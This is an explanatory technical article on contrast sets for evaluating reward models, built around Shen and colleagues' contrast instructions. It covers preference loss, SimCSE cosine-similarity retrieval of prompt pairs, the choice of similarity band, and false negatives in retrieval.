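# Contrast Sets for Reward Models: Testing Whether a Score Depends on the Fit Between Prompt and Response

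## Reward models, preference accuracy and contrast sets

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score. It is trained to give higher scores to responses people prefer, and developers use the scores to train chatbots, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A contrast set is a group of test inputs that differ slightly but have different correct answers. A test called contrast instructions applies this idea to reward models. It takes two similar prompts that need different answers, each with its own human-preferred response, and checks whether the reward model's scores change appropriately when the prompt changes. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the test in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*.

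Their first example uses two questions that differ by one letter: what RAM stands for in computing, and what ROM stands for. The answers are "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory". Each answer is short, fluent and correct for one of the questions, so neither can be identified as worse without the question. If a reward model's score depends on the fit between prompt and response, it should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" when the question is about RAM, and below it when the question is about ROM. It should also score "Random Access Memory" higher under the RAM question than under the ROM question. A model that used only the wording of the answers would rank them in the same order both times, and would therefore be wrong about one of the questions.

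### How a reward model learns its scores

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. In the last step, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. No one needs to review individual responses during this last step, which makes the method attractive but also creates a weakness. If the reward model gives high scores to answers that do not fit the question, the algorithm will push the language model towards such answers.

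RLHF was once nearly all of the training a language model received after its initial training on text. Lambert now treats it as one part of a longer process. For mathematics and code, developers often reward a response when it passes a program's check against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the use of rubrics by some developers for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. A language model checks each one, and the results are combined into a single score. Learned reward models remain central to what Lambert calls preference fine-tuning, which deals with style and with preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

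The usual recipe for training one has changed little, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still calls it standard. The developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to that same prompt. The preference labels usually come from human annotators, from another language model with careful instructions, or from both. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability that a judge prefers y⁺:

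P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the ranking loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.5 and the rejected one −0.5. The gap is 2, which gives a probability of about 0.88 (the sigmoid of 2) and a loss of about 0.13. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −2 and the loss rises to about 2.13. Training therefore widens the gap in the right direction, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 99.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and −0.5, and the loss does not constrain any amount that a prompt adds equally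 to all its responses.

A reward model receives the prompt as input and could make full use of it. But both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the loss never compares a response under the right prompt with the same response under a wrong one. The training data therefore determines how much the model learns to rely on the prompt.

### What ordinary accuracy leaves open

Researchers commonly evaluate a reward model by setting aside some preference pairs before training and counting how often the model scores the human-preferred response higher. This share is the model's ordinary preference accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Some benchmarks make the task harder by adding wrong answers. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the model must pick the one correct response from four, so guessing gives 25%. The best reward model in the paper's results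 averaged 84.1% across six domains. Both formats compare responses to the same prompt, as training does.

A reward model can therefore do well on such pairs without making much use of the prompt. If annotators preferred the longer response in 70% of the pairs, a scorer that only counted words would reach 70% accuracy, even with every prompt deleted from the test. A trained reward model can find subtler cues of the same kind, such as fluency, confident phrasing or neat formatting. Rejected responses often have faults that a reader could spot without knowing the question. Shen and colleagues note in the ICLR 2024 version of their paper that it is easy to tell a clearly good response from a clearly bad one, and that a test full of such pairs will probably overestimate the reward model.

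An accurate reward model may still take the prompt into account. A high accuracy score is compatible with both close reading and the shortcut, so telling them apart requires test items on which the two give different results.

### Contrast sets

Language researchers had run into the same problem in other tasks some years earlier. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that datasets have systematic gaps. For example, in one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where the sentence does follow. A model can score well by exploiting that pattern in the training data, because the same people and procedures produced the test data. Collecting more data in the same way would reproduce the gap.

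They propose testing closely around individual examples. Take a test input x, which they call the pivot, a measure of distance d between inputs, and a small number ε. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each together with its correct label. "Boundary" here means this labelled neighbourhood, though in mathematics it more often means the surface between the labels. A contrast set is any sample from the neighbourhood, typically of inputs whose correct label differs from the pivot's. Suppose the pivot is a true statement that two chow dogs stand face to face in a picture. Changing the dogs to cats or the two to three makes it false. Nearly every word stays the same, so any accidental cues in the original sentence remain, and a model that relies on them will give the old answer.

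The accompanying measure is contrast consistency. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item correctly, including the pivot.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and ran a model at or near the best of its day on each. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
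| DROP: questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing: which word does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

The first two columns use each task's own measure (for DROP, one that gives partial credit), so the sizes of the drops are not strictly comparable between rows. The drop within each row is still clear, though PERSPECTRUM shows that it need not be large. To check whether the edited items were simply harder or more confusing, the researchers answered items that colleagues had written for four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, and on the dataset where they fell most, the model's score fell by 15.1.

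The parsing result is the closest to the worry about reward models. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but if the sentence ends "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". According to Gardner and colleagues, the parser almost always made the same choice for a given combination of words, such as "demanded talks with", even when the rest of the phrase changed.

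A reanalysis supports that reading. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, point out that accuracy limits consistency, so a low consistency can mean different things. If each set has two items and a model gets a share α of all items right, with its correct answers spread at random across the sets, it will get both items right in about α² of the sets. The parser's accuracy, averaged over original and edited items, was 55.3%, which would give a consistency of about 31% by chance, but its actual consistency was 17.3%. A model on ROPES, a reading comprehension dataset, had almost the same consistency, 17.6%, but its accuracy was only 40.1%, for which chance gives about 16%. Johnson and Marasović calculate that a model as accurate as the parser would almost certainly have been more consistent than it, while a model as accurate as the ROPES model would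 have had little chance of being more consistent. The calculation treats all items as equally difficult, which they concede is unrealistic, but the gap for the parser is large. One would also expect such a gap from a model that repeats its answer after the edit, since it gets exactly one item of each pair right. A reward model that ranked "Random Access Memory" first whatever the question would fail in the same way.

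The models in the table are old, and later ones do better. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, report that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, scored 84.3 on the original DROP items. Its consistency on the contrast sets was 53.5%, compared with 39.0% for the 2020 model. It still failed at least one item in nearly half the sets, though stronger models have since replaced it.

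Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure proves that the model is wrong somewhere near the pivot, but a model that passes has been tested only on the few neighbours that someone thought to write.

Researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its creators, wrote the edits. An edit usually took one to three minutes, so a thousand took 17 to 50 hours, though parsing examples took about fifteen minutes each. Gardner and colleagues advised against leaving the harder edits to software, because a program that can reliably change an input so that its correct answer changes must, in most cases, already be able to do the task. Others have automated the work anyway. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) mentions several projects that use text-generating models, and itself assembles contrast sets from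 existing questions by graph mining. When Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write edits, researchers generally judged that these followed the guidelines better than human edits did, but they were easier for the models being tested.

Preference data can avoid the objection. Every prompt in such a dataset already comes with a response that people preferred, so nobody has to work out a new correct answer after an edit. Shen and colleagues only need to find two similar prompts in the data. To do this, they need a measure of similarity that a computer can apply to thousands of prompts, whereas Gardner and colleagues had left the distance d to expert judgement.

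### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

The measure they chose relies on sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector, and its training aims to give texts of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. SimCSE, the model that Shen and colleagues use, produces 768 numbers per text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. One multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths:

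cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, let prompt A have the two-number vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, and compare it with three other prompts whose vectors also have length 5. For B = (4, 3), the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by the product of the lengths, 25, gives 0.96. For C = (0, 5), the sum is 0 + 20 = 20, which gives 0.80. For D = (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, which gives 0. B is therefore very similar to A, C is less similar and D is unrelated. Doubling A to (6, 8) would not change these values, because only direction matters.

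Shen and colleagues keep pairs of prompts whose similarity is between 0.75 and 0.9, so in this toy case A would be paired with C. Similarity does not show whether two prompts need different answers. A reworded question about RAM may well be as similar to the original as the question about ROM is, but the rewording does not change the correct answer.

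## Building the pairs: retrieving similar prompts from preference data

Shen and colleagues leave the choice of pairs to a program, which judges prompts by their similarity alone. The program needs a dataset in which people have already ranked several responses to each prompt. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the dataset into training, development and test parts. The reward model learns from the training part, and training stops when the model does best on the development part. Only the test part supplies contrast pairs.
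2. Turn each prompt in the test part into a vector with SimCSE.
3. For each prompt, retrieve other prompts whose vectors point in a similar direction.
4. Keep a pair if its cosine similarity lies in the similarity band, from 0.75 to 0.9.
5. Attach to each prompt the response that people preferred for it.
6. Store the two prompts, x_A and x_B, and their responses, y_A and y_B, as one test item: (x_A, x_B, y_A, y_B).

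Step 5 discards the rejected responses. Each response in a contrast pair was preferred over another response to its own prompt, so general quality is a weaker clue to which response belongs to which prompt.

### The four datasets

Shen and colleagues ran the procedure separately on four public datasets, each for a different task. The StackExchange dataset contains questions from a network of question-and-answer websites, along with people's answers. The WMT dataset comes from a yearly machine translation competition, and each prompt asks for the translation of a sentence. In RealSumm, the prompt contains a news article and the response is a summary. In the Twitter dataset, the prompt contains a tweet and the response is a paraphrase. For RealSumm and Twitter, people rated several candidate responses to each prompt on a quality scale.

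Only the StackExchange prompts look much like what people type into a chatbot. In each of the other three datasets, the request stays the same and only the input text changes, so similar prompts are those with similar sentences, articles or tweets. For example, one WMT pair is two German sentences about the same disaster in Indonesia. Both give the death toll as 410, but one mentions a tsunami and the other names the province. Each English translation is fluent but would be a mistranslation of the other sentence.

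### A pair about primary colours

For example, one StackExchange pair matches "What are the three primary colors in the subtractive color models?" with "What're the three primary colors in the additive color models?" Subtractive models describe inks and dyes, which absorb light, while additive models describe mixtures of coloured light, as on a screen.

Both questions are in the test part of the dataset (step 1). SimCSE turns each into a vector (step 2). The questions share nearly all their words, so a search for the neighbours of one finds the other (step 3). Their similarity falls inside the band, so the program keeps the pair (step 4), though Shen and colleagues do not report the exact similarity. The program then looks up the preferred answers, "The subtractive primaries are cyan, magenta, and yellow" and "They're red, green, and blue" (step 5). The stored item holds the subtractive question,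 the additive question and their answers, in that order (step 6).

The pair works as a contrast pair because each answer is right for one question and wrong for the other. However, the first answer repeats the word "subtractive" from its question, so a scorer could match the two just by counting shared words. The second answer contains no such clue. A human editor might have removed the clue from the first answer, but retrieval leaves answers as people wrote them.

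### Unchecked answers and missing details

Every step is automatic, and Shen and colleagues say the method works with any preference or instruction-tuning dataset. But no step compares y_A with y_B or checks whether y_B would also be an acceptable response to x_A. The upper limit of the band is the only protection against pairing two prompts with the same request, and it doesn't take the responses into account.

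Suppose the preferred answer to the subtractive question had explained both colour models, as a helpful answer might. It would then also suit the additive question, perhaps better than the short answer stored with that question. A reward model could reasonably score the longer answer higher under both questions, but the test would count one of those choices as an error. This risk depends on the task. Two different German sentences will nearly always need different translations, but the same paraphrase may suit two tweets about one event, as in one of the paper's examples.

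The paper also omits several details needed to repeat the work, most importantly the number of pairs in each set. Shen and colleagues refer to a table for the four sets' "statistics", but it contains only examples. The number of pairs matters because a scorer that guesses on 100 pairs will land five or more points away from 50% more than a third of the time, while on 10,000 pairs it will practically never do so.

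The paper also does not specify which version of SimCSE was used, how many neighbours were retrieved for each prompt, or whether one prompt can appear in several pairs. If a few prompts in a crowded topic supply many of the pairs, the set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The similarity band is 0.75 to 0.9 in the main text, but an appendix gives 0.8 to 0.9 as an example. It is also unclear whether the embeddings included the fixed request, such as an instruction to translate, along with the sentence that follows it. If they did, the shared wording would make all the prompts in a dataset look more alike. The first version of the paper links to a public repository for the four datasets and the code.

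### The quality check

Shen and colleagues tested the finished sets and report the results in an appendix to the ICLR version. Three of the authors had already judged 100 randomly chosen items by majority vote, without search engines or other tools. For the quality check, annotators could use search engines and other tools, including Google Translate for the WMT pairs. GPT-4 also judged the sets. It was told to read two prompt-response pairs and pick the one people would prefer for relevance, coherence and helpfulness.

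The table gives the percentage of correct choices. For response consistency, the prompt stays fixed and the judge chooses between the two responses. For instruction consistency, the response stays fixed and the judge chooses between the two prompts.

| Judge | Metric | StackExchange | WMT | Twitter | RealSumm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without tools | Response consistency | 81.0 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
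| People without tools | Instruction consistency | 82.1 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 |
| People with tools | Response consistency | 93.2 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| People with tools | Instruction consistency | 92.3 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 95.4 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | Response consistency | 91.2 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4 | Instruction consistency | 91.8 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 96.2 | 96.0 |

These figures suggest that most of the pairs are sound. If both responses suited both prompts equally well, a judge could only guess and would be right half the time. With an accuracy of 96%, about 8% of the pairs could therefore be faulty in this way, or fewer if the judges also made other mistakes. For StackExchange, where the judges did worst, the same reasoning gives between 14% and 18%.

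This estimate may be too favorable. Responses often repeat names and phrases from their prompts, so a judge can often tell which response belongs to which prompt even when either would be acceptable. High accuracy is good evidence that a careful reader can match responses to prompts, but weaker evidence that people would think the swapped response worse, which is what a preference label is supposed to mean.

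The large gain from tools is also partly puzzling. A search engine should help with technical questions on StackExchange, and a translation program with German. But accuracy also rose by 13 to 18.5 points on Twitter and RealSumm, even though those prompts contain the whole text to be paraphrased or summarised. The annotators may have taken more care the second time. Shen and colleagues do not report who the annotators were or how many items they judged, though a figure such as 99.4% cannot come from exactly 100 items.

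GPT-4 also had an easier task than a reward model does. It was given both candidates at once and could compare them, whereas a reward model scores each prompt-response pair separately.

### Editing the prompt instead

The main alternative to retrieval is to edit an existing prompt. An expert who does this by hand decides exactly what changes. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset creators to list the phenomena they want to test before writing any edits, and to label each edit with the phenomenon it targets. The labels help locate a model's weaknesses. On edited passages from DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, their model scored 67.5 where the edit added a reasoning step and 47.3 where it changed the order of events.

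Retrieved pairs don't have such labels. The two colour questions differ by one term, but the next pair in the set may differ in topic, length and level of detail. When a reward model fails on that pair, the researcher can't tell which difference the model missed.

Editing prompts by hand is slow, but for reward models, collecting responses to the edited prompts would take more work than the editing. A newly written prompt has no responses, so someone would have to write several and others would have to rank them before it had a human-preferred response. Retrieving similar prompts from existing preference data avoids all of this work and requires only some computing time.

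Software can make the edits faster, but it must also work out the new answer. In *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020) automated the process for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their program uses a detailed computer grammar of English to turn a sentence into a representation of its structure and meaning. A rule then changes one feature, for example by making the sentence passive, putting it in the future or adding "may". The grammar generates sentences from the changed representation, and a small language model picks the most natural one.

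A second set of rules supplies the new label. "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", assuming she cannot do both at once. If the first sentence becomes "Alice may be driving a car", a rule changes the label to neutral, because she might not be driving.

The program could transform only about a fifth of the sentence pairs in the two datasets that Li and colleagues used. Three experts reviewed 100 of the results. They agreed with 92% of the labels where the edit was supposed to preserve the label, but with only 76% where it was supposed to change it. In one example of an error from Li and colleagues, moving two sentences to different times should make them neutral, but "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating". This supports Gardner and colleagues' warning about leaving such edits to software.

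Wrong labels also make the test results hard to interpret. RoBERTa-large, a strong model at the time, matched the labels on 90.9% of the original pairs but only 15.1% of those with "may" added to the first sentence. After training on data that included edits of this kind, it matched 99.1%. Since the experts accepted only about three quarters of the labels on label-changing edits, a model that agrees with nearly all of them has probably learned the labelling rule, including its mistakes.

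### Having a language model write the second prompt

A language model can make freer changes than a grammar can. In *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, to write variants of factual questions. They gave it a question, its answer and some worked examples, and asked for a similar question with a different answer. "Who wrote the music for the national anthem?" became a question about who wrote the lyrics, and the answer changed from John Stafford Smith to Francis Scott Key. They used a language model because crowd workers who aren't experts in a subject find it hard to tell which edited questions still have an answer.

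InstructGPT had trouble with this too, often just adding a word such as "first", "last" or "original". This usually produced a question nobody could answer, so Zhang and colleagues discarded those variants. They also required that a variant differ from the original by no more than three words and have an embedding similarity of at least 0.95, measured with an embedding model other than SimCSE. They could require such close pairs because they did not rely on similarity to show that the answers differed. A separate model, trained to recognise paraphrases, removed variants that only reworded the original. For most of the rest, crowd workers judged whether the variant was good and searched for its answer, and a question was kept only if two independent answers agreed.

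This left 2,293 questions, and Zhang and colleagues added 1,050 from an existing dataset of ambiguous questions and their clarified versions. The typical variant written by InstructGPT differs from its original by about one word, and in 22.5% of the edits the new word is the opposite of the old one. Writing variants gives a researcher more control than retrieving similar prompts, and the answers here went through a check that Shen and colleagues' pairs did not.

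However, the method suits short factual answers. Zhang and colleagues limited the answers to the InstructGPT questions to five words, so annotators could look each one up and easily see whether two answers were the same. A preferred reply on StackExchange may run to several paragraphs. Two such replies can give the same advice in different words, or share most of their text but differ on the one point that matters. Checking that an answer is correct also does not show that people prefer it to others, which is what a reward model learns to predict.

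Zhang and colleagues combined retrieval with checking to get extra training data. They searched a large machine-made collection of questions and answers for neighbours of their original questions, then applied the same filters for wording, similarity, paraphrase and difference of answer. This gave them about 33,000 usable questions. Shen and colleagues could have added the paraphrase filter to their procedure with little extra work. It would have removed some of the prompts that ask for the same thing in other words, but it would not have caught an answer that happens to suit two different questions.

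## The similarity band: why pairs must be neither too close nor too far apart

The only reason Shen and colleagues give for the similarity band is that the two prompts should be similar without meaning the same thing. The lower limit of 0.75 keeps out pairs that are too easy, and the upper limit of 0.9 keeps out those with no right answer.

Suppose the test paired a question about boiling an egg with one about renewing a passport. One answer mentions water and a saucepan, and the other mentions a form and a photograph, so a reward model could match each answer to its question by topic alone. Matching by topic would not work for a question about RAM and one about ROM, because both answers are on topic for both questions. If most pairs were like the egg and the passport, a high score on the test would show only that the model can recognise a topic.

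At the other extreme, the test might pair "How long should I boil an egg?" with "For how many minutes do I boil an egg?" A good answer to one is a good answer to the other. The test would still count each answer as correct only for its own question, so the labels would be arbitrary. A reward model with perfect judgement would fail about half of these comparisons.

### How interchangeable answers limit the score

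It is easy to calculate how much damage such pairs do. Let q be the share of pairs whose answers are interchangeable, and imagine a perfect scorer, which always gives the higher score to the response people would prefer. On the sound pairs, a share of 1 − q, it is always right. On the others it has an even chance of agreeing with the label. Its expected accuracy is therefore

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

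The same holds if one answer is better for both prompts, as an answer explaining both colour models might be. The perfect scorer is then right for one prompt and wrong for the other, and it is arbitrary which prompt is called A, so the average is again one half.

Weaker scorers lose less accuracy. A scorer that is right on a share a of the sound pairs has an expected overall accuracy of (1 − q)a + q/2, so the expected gap between any two scorers is multiplied by 1 − q. The table compares a perfect scorer with one that is right on 80% of the sound pairs. Figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

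| Interchangeable pairs (q) | Perfect scorer | 80% scorer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 78.5 | 19 |
| 10 | 95 | 77 | 18 |
| 20 | 90 | 74 | 16 |
| 40 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| 70 | 65 | 59 | 6 |

A few bad pairs lower a good scorer's accuracy only slightly. If q is about 8%, as the quality check suggests, the ceiling is 96%, and no plausible error in that estimate would reduce a good scorer to 50%. The ceiling still matters when a researcher compares two models, or compares a model with people, and it may differ between datasets.

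### Two reported ranges and no experiment

Both versions of the paper by Shen and colleagues give the similarity band as 0.75 to 0.9 in the main text but "e.g., [0.8, 0.9]" in the appendix. The appendix range may just be an example, or it may be left over from an earlier setting.

The difference could be larger than it looks. In most collections of text, the number of pairs falls steeply as similarity rises, so the range from 0.75 to 0.8 may well contain more pairs than the rest of the band. It should also contain the pairs that are easiest to solve by topic.

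Shen and colleagues did not vary the similarity limits, so their results do not show how much the limits matter. They also did not break down the results by similarity, so a reader cannot tell whether reward models do better at 0.76 than at 0.89. The paper does plot accuracy against a similarity threshold that runs from 0.75 to 1.0, but that threshold is part of RewardFusion, a method that averages a response's score with the scores of similar training examples. The threshold determines which training examples to include and does not affect which prompts the test pairs together.

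### The band and the paper's own examples

Shen and colleagues print one example pair from each dataset, and two of the four raise doubts about the band.

Both news articles in the RealSumm pair are human-interest stories about people losing hope, which may be why the embedding model put them close together. In one, storms have left Mary Ann Diano of Staten Island, New York, "homeless and hopeless". In the other, Denise and Glen Higgs, a couple from Devon, England, have almost given up hope of having a child after his cancer treatment, and then have a daughter through IVF. The articles have no person, place or event in common. A reader who knew only the names could match each summary to its article, so the lower limit should exclude pairs like this.

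The Twitter pair has the opposite problem. Both tweets report that EJ Manuel was, or would be, the first quarterback chosen in the draft, in which American football teams pick new players. The paraphrases are "My boy EJ Manuel being the 1st QB picked" and "EJ Manuel selected as the 1st QB in the 2013 NFL Draft". Either would be a fair paraphrase of either tweet. The second paraphrase includes the year and the league, which the first tweet left out, and the first keeps the friendly tone of its own tweet ("my bro"). A judge can use these details to match each paraphrase to its tweet, but people probably would not strongly prefer one to the other.

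A crude scorer shows how well shared words alone can match responses to prompts. The table counts the distinct words that each response shares with each prompt, ignoring capitalization. The counts use only the text printed in the paper, which truncates the RealSumm articles and summaries.

| Example pair | Prompt A: own response / other response | Prompt B: own response / other response |
|---|---|---|
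| StackExchange (primary colours) | 3 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| WMT (earthquake in Indonesia) | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Twitter (EJ Manuel) | 6 / 5 | 9 / 5 |
| RealSumm (Diano and Higgs) | 8 / 3 | 16 / 1 |

The word counter picks the right response in six of the eight comparisons, ties in one and fails in one. Its margin is by far the widest on RealSumm, where the first article and the wrong summary share only the words "and", "was" and "the". Even on the German sentences, it gets a tie and a narrow win because of the number 410 and the word "tsunami".

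The four example pairs show that the band let through at least one pair that was too far apart and one that was arguably too close. They also show that a word-counting baseline would have been worth reporting for each dataset. Because the pairs were chosen as illustrations, they can't show what the full sets are like.

### Why 0.75 means different things for different encoders

The same limits could also select quite different pairs with another embedding model, because the meaning of a cosine similarity of 0.75 depends on how the model learned to spread texts out.

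*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) describes two ways to train the encoder that Shen and colleagues used. The unsupervised version learns from a million sentences from English Wikipedia. The encoder processes each sentence twice, and dropout, a standard training technique, switches off a random tenth of the values inside the network each time, so the two resulting vectors differ slightly. Training pulls these two vectors together and pushes them away from the vectors of other sentences. The supervised version learns from sentences that people wrote in sets: a premise, a sentence that must be true if the premise is, and one that must be false. Training pulls the true sentence towards the premise and pushes the false one away.

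Both versions use the same kind of loss. Let h be the vector of a sentence and h⁺ the vector of its partner. For a batch of sentences,

loss = −log( e^(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) / sum of e^(cos(h, k)/τ) over all candidates k ),

where the candidates are h⁺ and the vectors that should be further away. The fraction is the probability with which the encoder picks out the right partner. The constant τ, called the temperature, determines how much a given gap in similarity counts. Gao and colleagues set it to 0.05. A candidate that is 0.15 closer than another, which is the full width of Shen and colleagues' band, then gets e³, or about 20, times the probability. At a temperature of 0.1 it would get only about 4.5 times the probability, so training would have to open up wider gaps to reach the same confidence.

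Standard evaluations do not correct for this. Gao and colleagues evaluate their encoder using Spearman's correlation, which compares only how the encoder and human raters order sentence pairs by similarity. A temperature of 0.01 gave 85.4 and a temperature of 0.05 gave 86.2, so the two encoders order pairs about equally well, but they can still give a score of 0.75 to different pairs.

A fixed band can select different pairs under two encoders that rank every pair the same way. Suppose a second encoder's similarities are the squares of SimCSE's. If all the similarities are positive, the order of the pairs stays the same, and so does Spearman's correlation. But a pair at 0.75 would now be at 0.56, below the band, and the pairs inside the band would be those that SimCSE places between 0.87 and 0.95, many of them above the original upper limit. A researcher who changed encoders and kept the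 same limits would end up with a set full of near-paraphrases.

Encoders differ in how widely their similarity scores spread. Those such as BERT, an older language model from which SimCSE can start, tend to produce vectors in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences point in similar directions. When Gao and colleagues plotted similarities for the same sentence pairs, SimCSE's scores were generally more spread out than those from BERT or SBERT, an earlier sentence encoder. Shen and colleagues do not distinguish between the two versions of SimCSE, which may also score contrast pairs differently. Only the supervised version is trained to push contradictory sentences apart, which might lower the similarity of prompts that differ in one opposing term, such as "additive" and "subtractive".

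Another distortion, reported by Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, is that the cosine similarity of BERT's word vectors is too low for frequent words compared with human judgements. They studied single words, so we don't know how much of the effect carries over to whole prompts. If it does carry over, prompts in everyday language would have to be more alike than technical ones to reach 0.75.

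### The effect of shared task wording

Every prompt in three of the four datasets contains the fixed request, which could greatly affect the similarities if the embeddings included it.

In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) transform embeddings so that each axis has an interpretable meaning, then read cosine similarity as a sum of one term per axis. Each term measures the meaning that two texts share along that axis. Two prompts that both ask for a translation would share whatever meaning the request contributes, even if the sentences to be translated are very different.

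A simplified model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a prompt's vector is the sum of a part for the request, with length t, and a part for the specific text, with length 1, at right angles to each other. If the specific parts have a cosine similarity of c, the whole prompts have a similarity of

(t² + c) / (t² + 1).

Without the request (t = 0), two unrelated texts with c = 0 have a similarity of 0, and two related texts with c = 0.6 have a similarity of 0.6. Neither pair is in the band. If the request counts as much as the text (t = 1), the similarities become 0.5 and 0.8, so only the related pair is in the band. If the request counts twice as much as the text (t = 2), they become 0.8 and 0.92, so the unrelated pair is in the band and the related pair is above it.

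The effect should go in the same direction in an encoder, even though an encoder doesn't literally add two such parts together. This might explain why the Staten Island and Devon articles were paired, though their shared theme and newspaper style might be enough to explain it.

### Can cosine similarity be meaningless?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, make a more radical criticism. They study linear models of the kind that recommend films or products, which learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, the numerator of the cosine formula. They prove that, under one common training objective, the data do not determine the cosine similarities between items.

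Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first number of every item vector by 3 and divide the first number of every user vector by 3, the changes cancel out and all the predictions stay the same. But the items now have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both versions do equally well on the training objective. Steck and colleagues show that, in one extreme case, a permissible rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly 0.

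This argument does not apply directly to the similarity band. A second common objective, which limits the size of the user and item vectors separately, removes the freedom to rescale. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them. They suggest several remedies, including training on cosine similarity itself, as SimCSE does. SimCSE's similarities are therefore not arbitrary in the same way as the linear models' similarities. The temperature, training data and shared wording still affect the scale, which is reason enough not to reuse one encoder's cutoff for another.

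A similarity threshold means little unless the encoder is also known. Zhang and colleagues used a different encoder and set a minimum of 0.95, so all their pairs would be too close by Shen and colleagues' standard.

### False negatives in retrieval

Researchers who train search systems have long faced the problem at the upper limit. A system learns from a query, a passage that answers it (a positive) and passages that do not (negatives). Random negatives are too easy to teach it much, so developers look for hard negatives, which are passages that an existing system ranks as similar to the query but nobody has labelled as answers. Some of these do answer the query, because annotators read only a few passages per query. These false negatives correspond to contrast pairs with interchangeable answers.

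Interchangeable answers can be very common. *NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding from the developers of RocketQA, an earlier search system. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web queries and passages, about 70% of the passages most similar to a query should have been labeled as positives. If 70% of contrast pairs had interchangeable answers, even a perfect scorer would reach only 65% accuracy. The comparison is loose, because many web pages may answer the same query, whereas a preference dataset has far fewer responses, each written for a particular prompt. But the finding shows the risk of simply taking the closest matches.

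The rate of false negatives also varies widely between datasets. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to look for false negatives, then used GPT-4o, a stronger and more expensive model, to check the cases it flagged. In MS MARCO, with about 25 hard negatives per query, 326,301 of 485,823 training examples (67%) contained at least one false negative, although the paper's text gives the figure as up to 56%. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the share was under 6%, with 20 negatives per query. These figures count queries with any false negative, so the share of passages that are false negatives must be much lower. Across all the datasets, 58% of the affected queries had only one. There is little reason to expect a single band to suit translations, tweets, news articles and technical questions when false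 negatives can be so much more common in one collection than in another.

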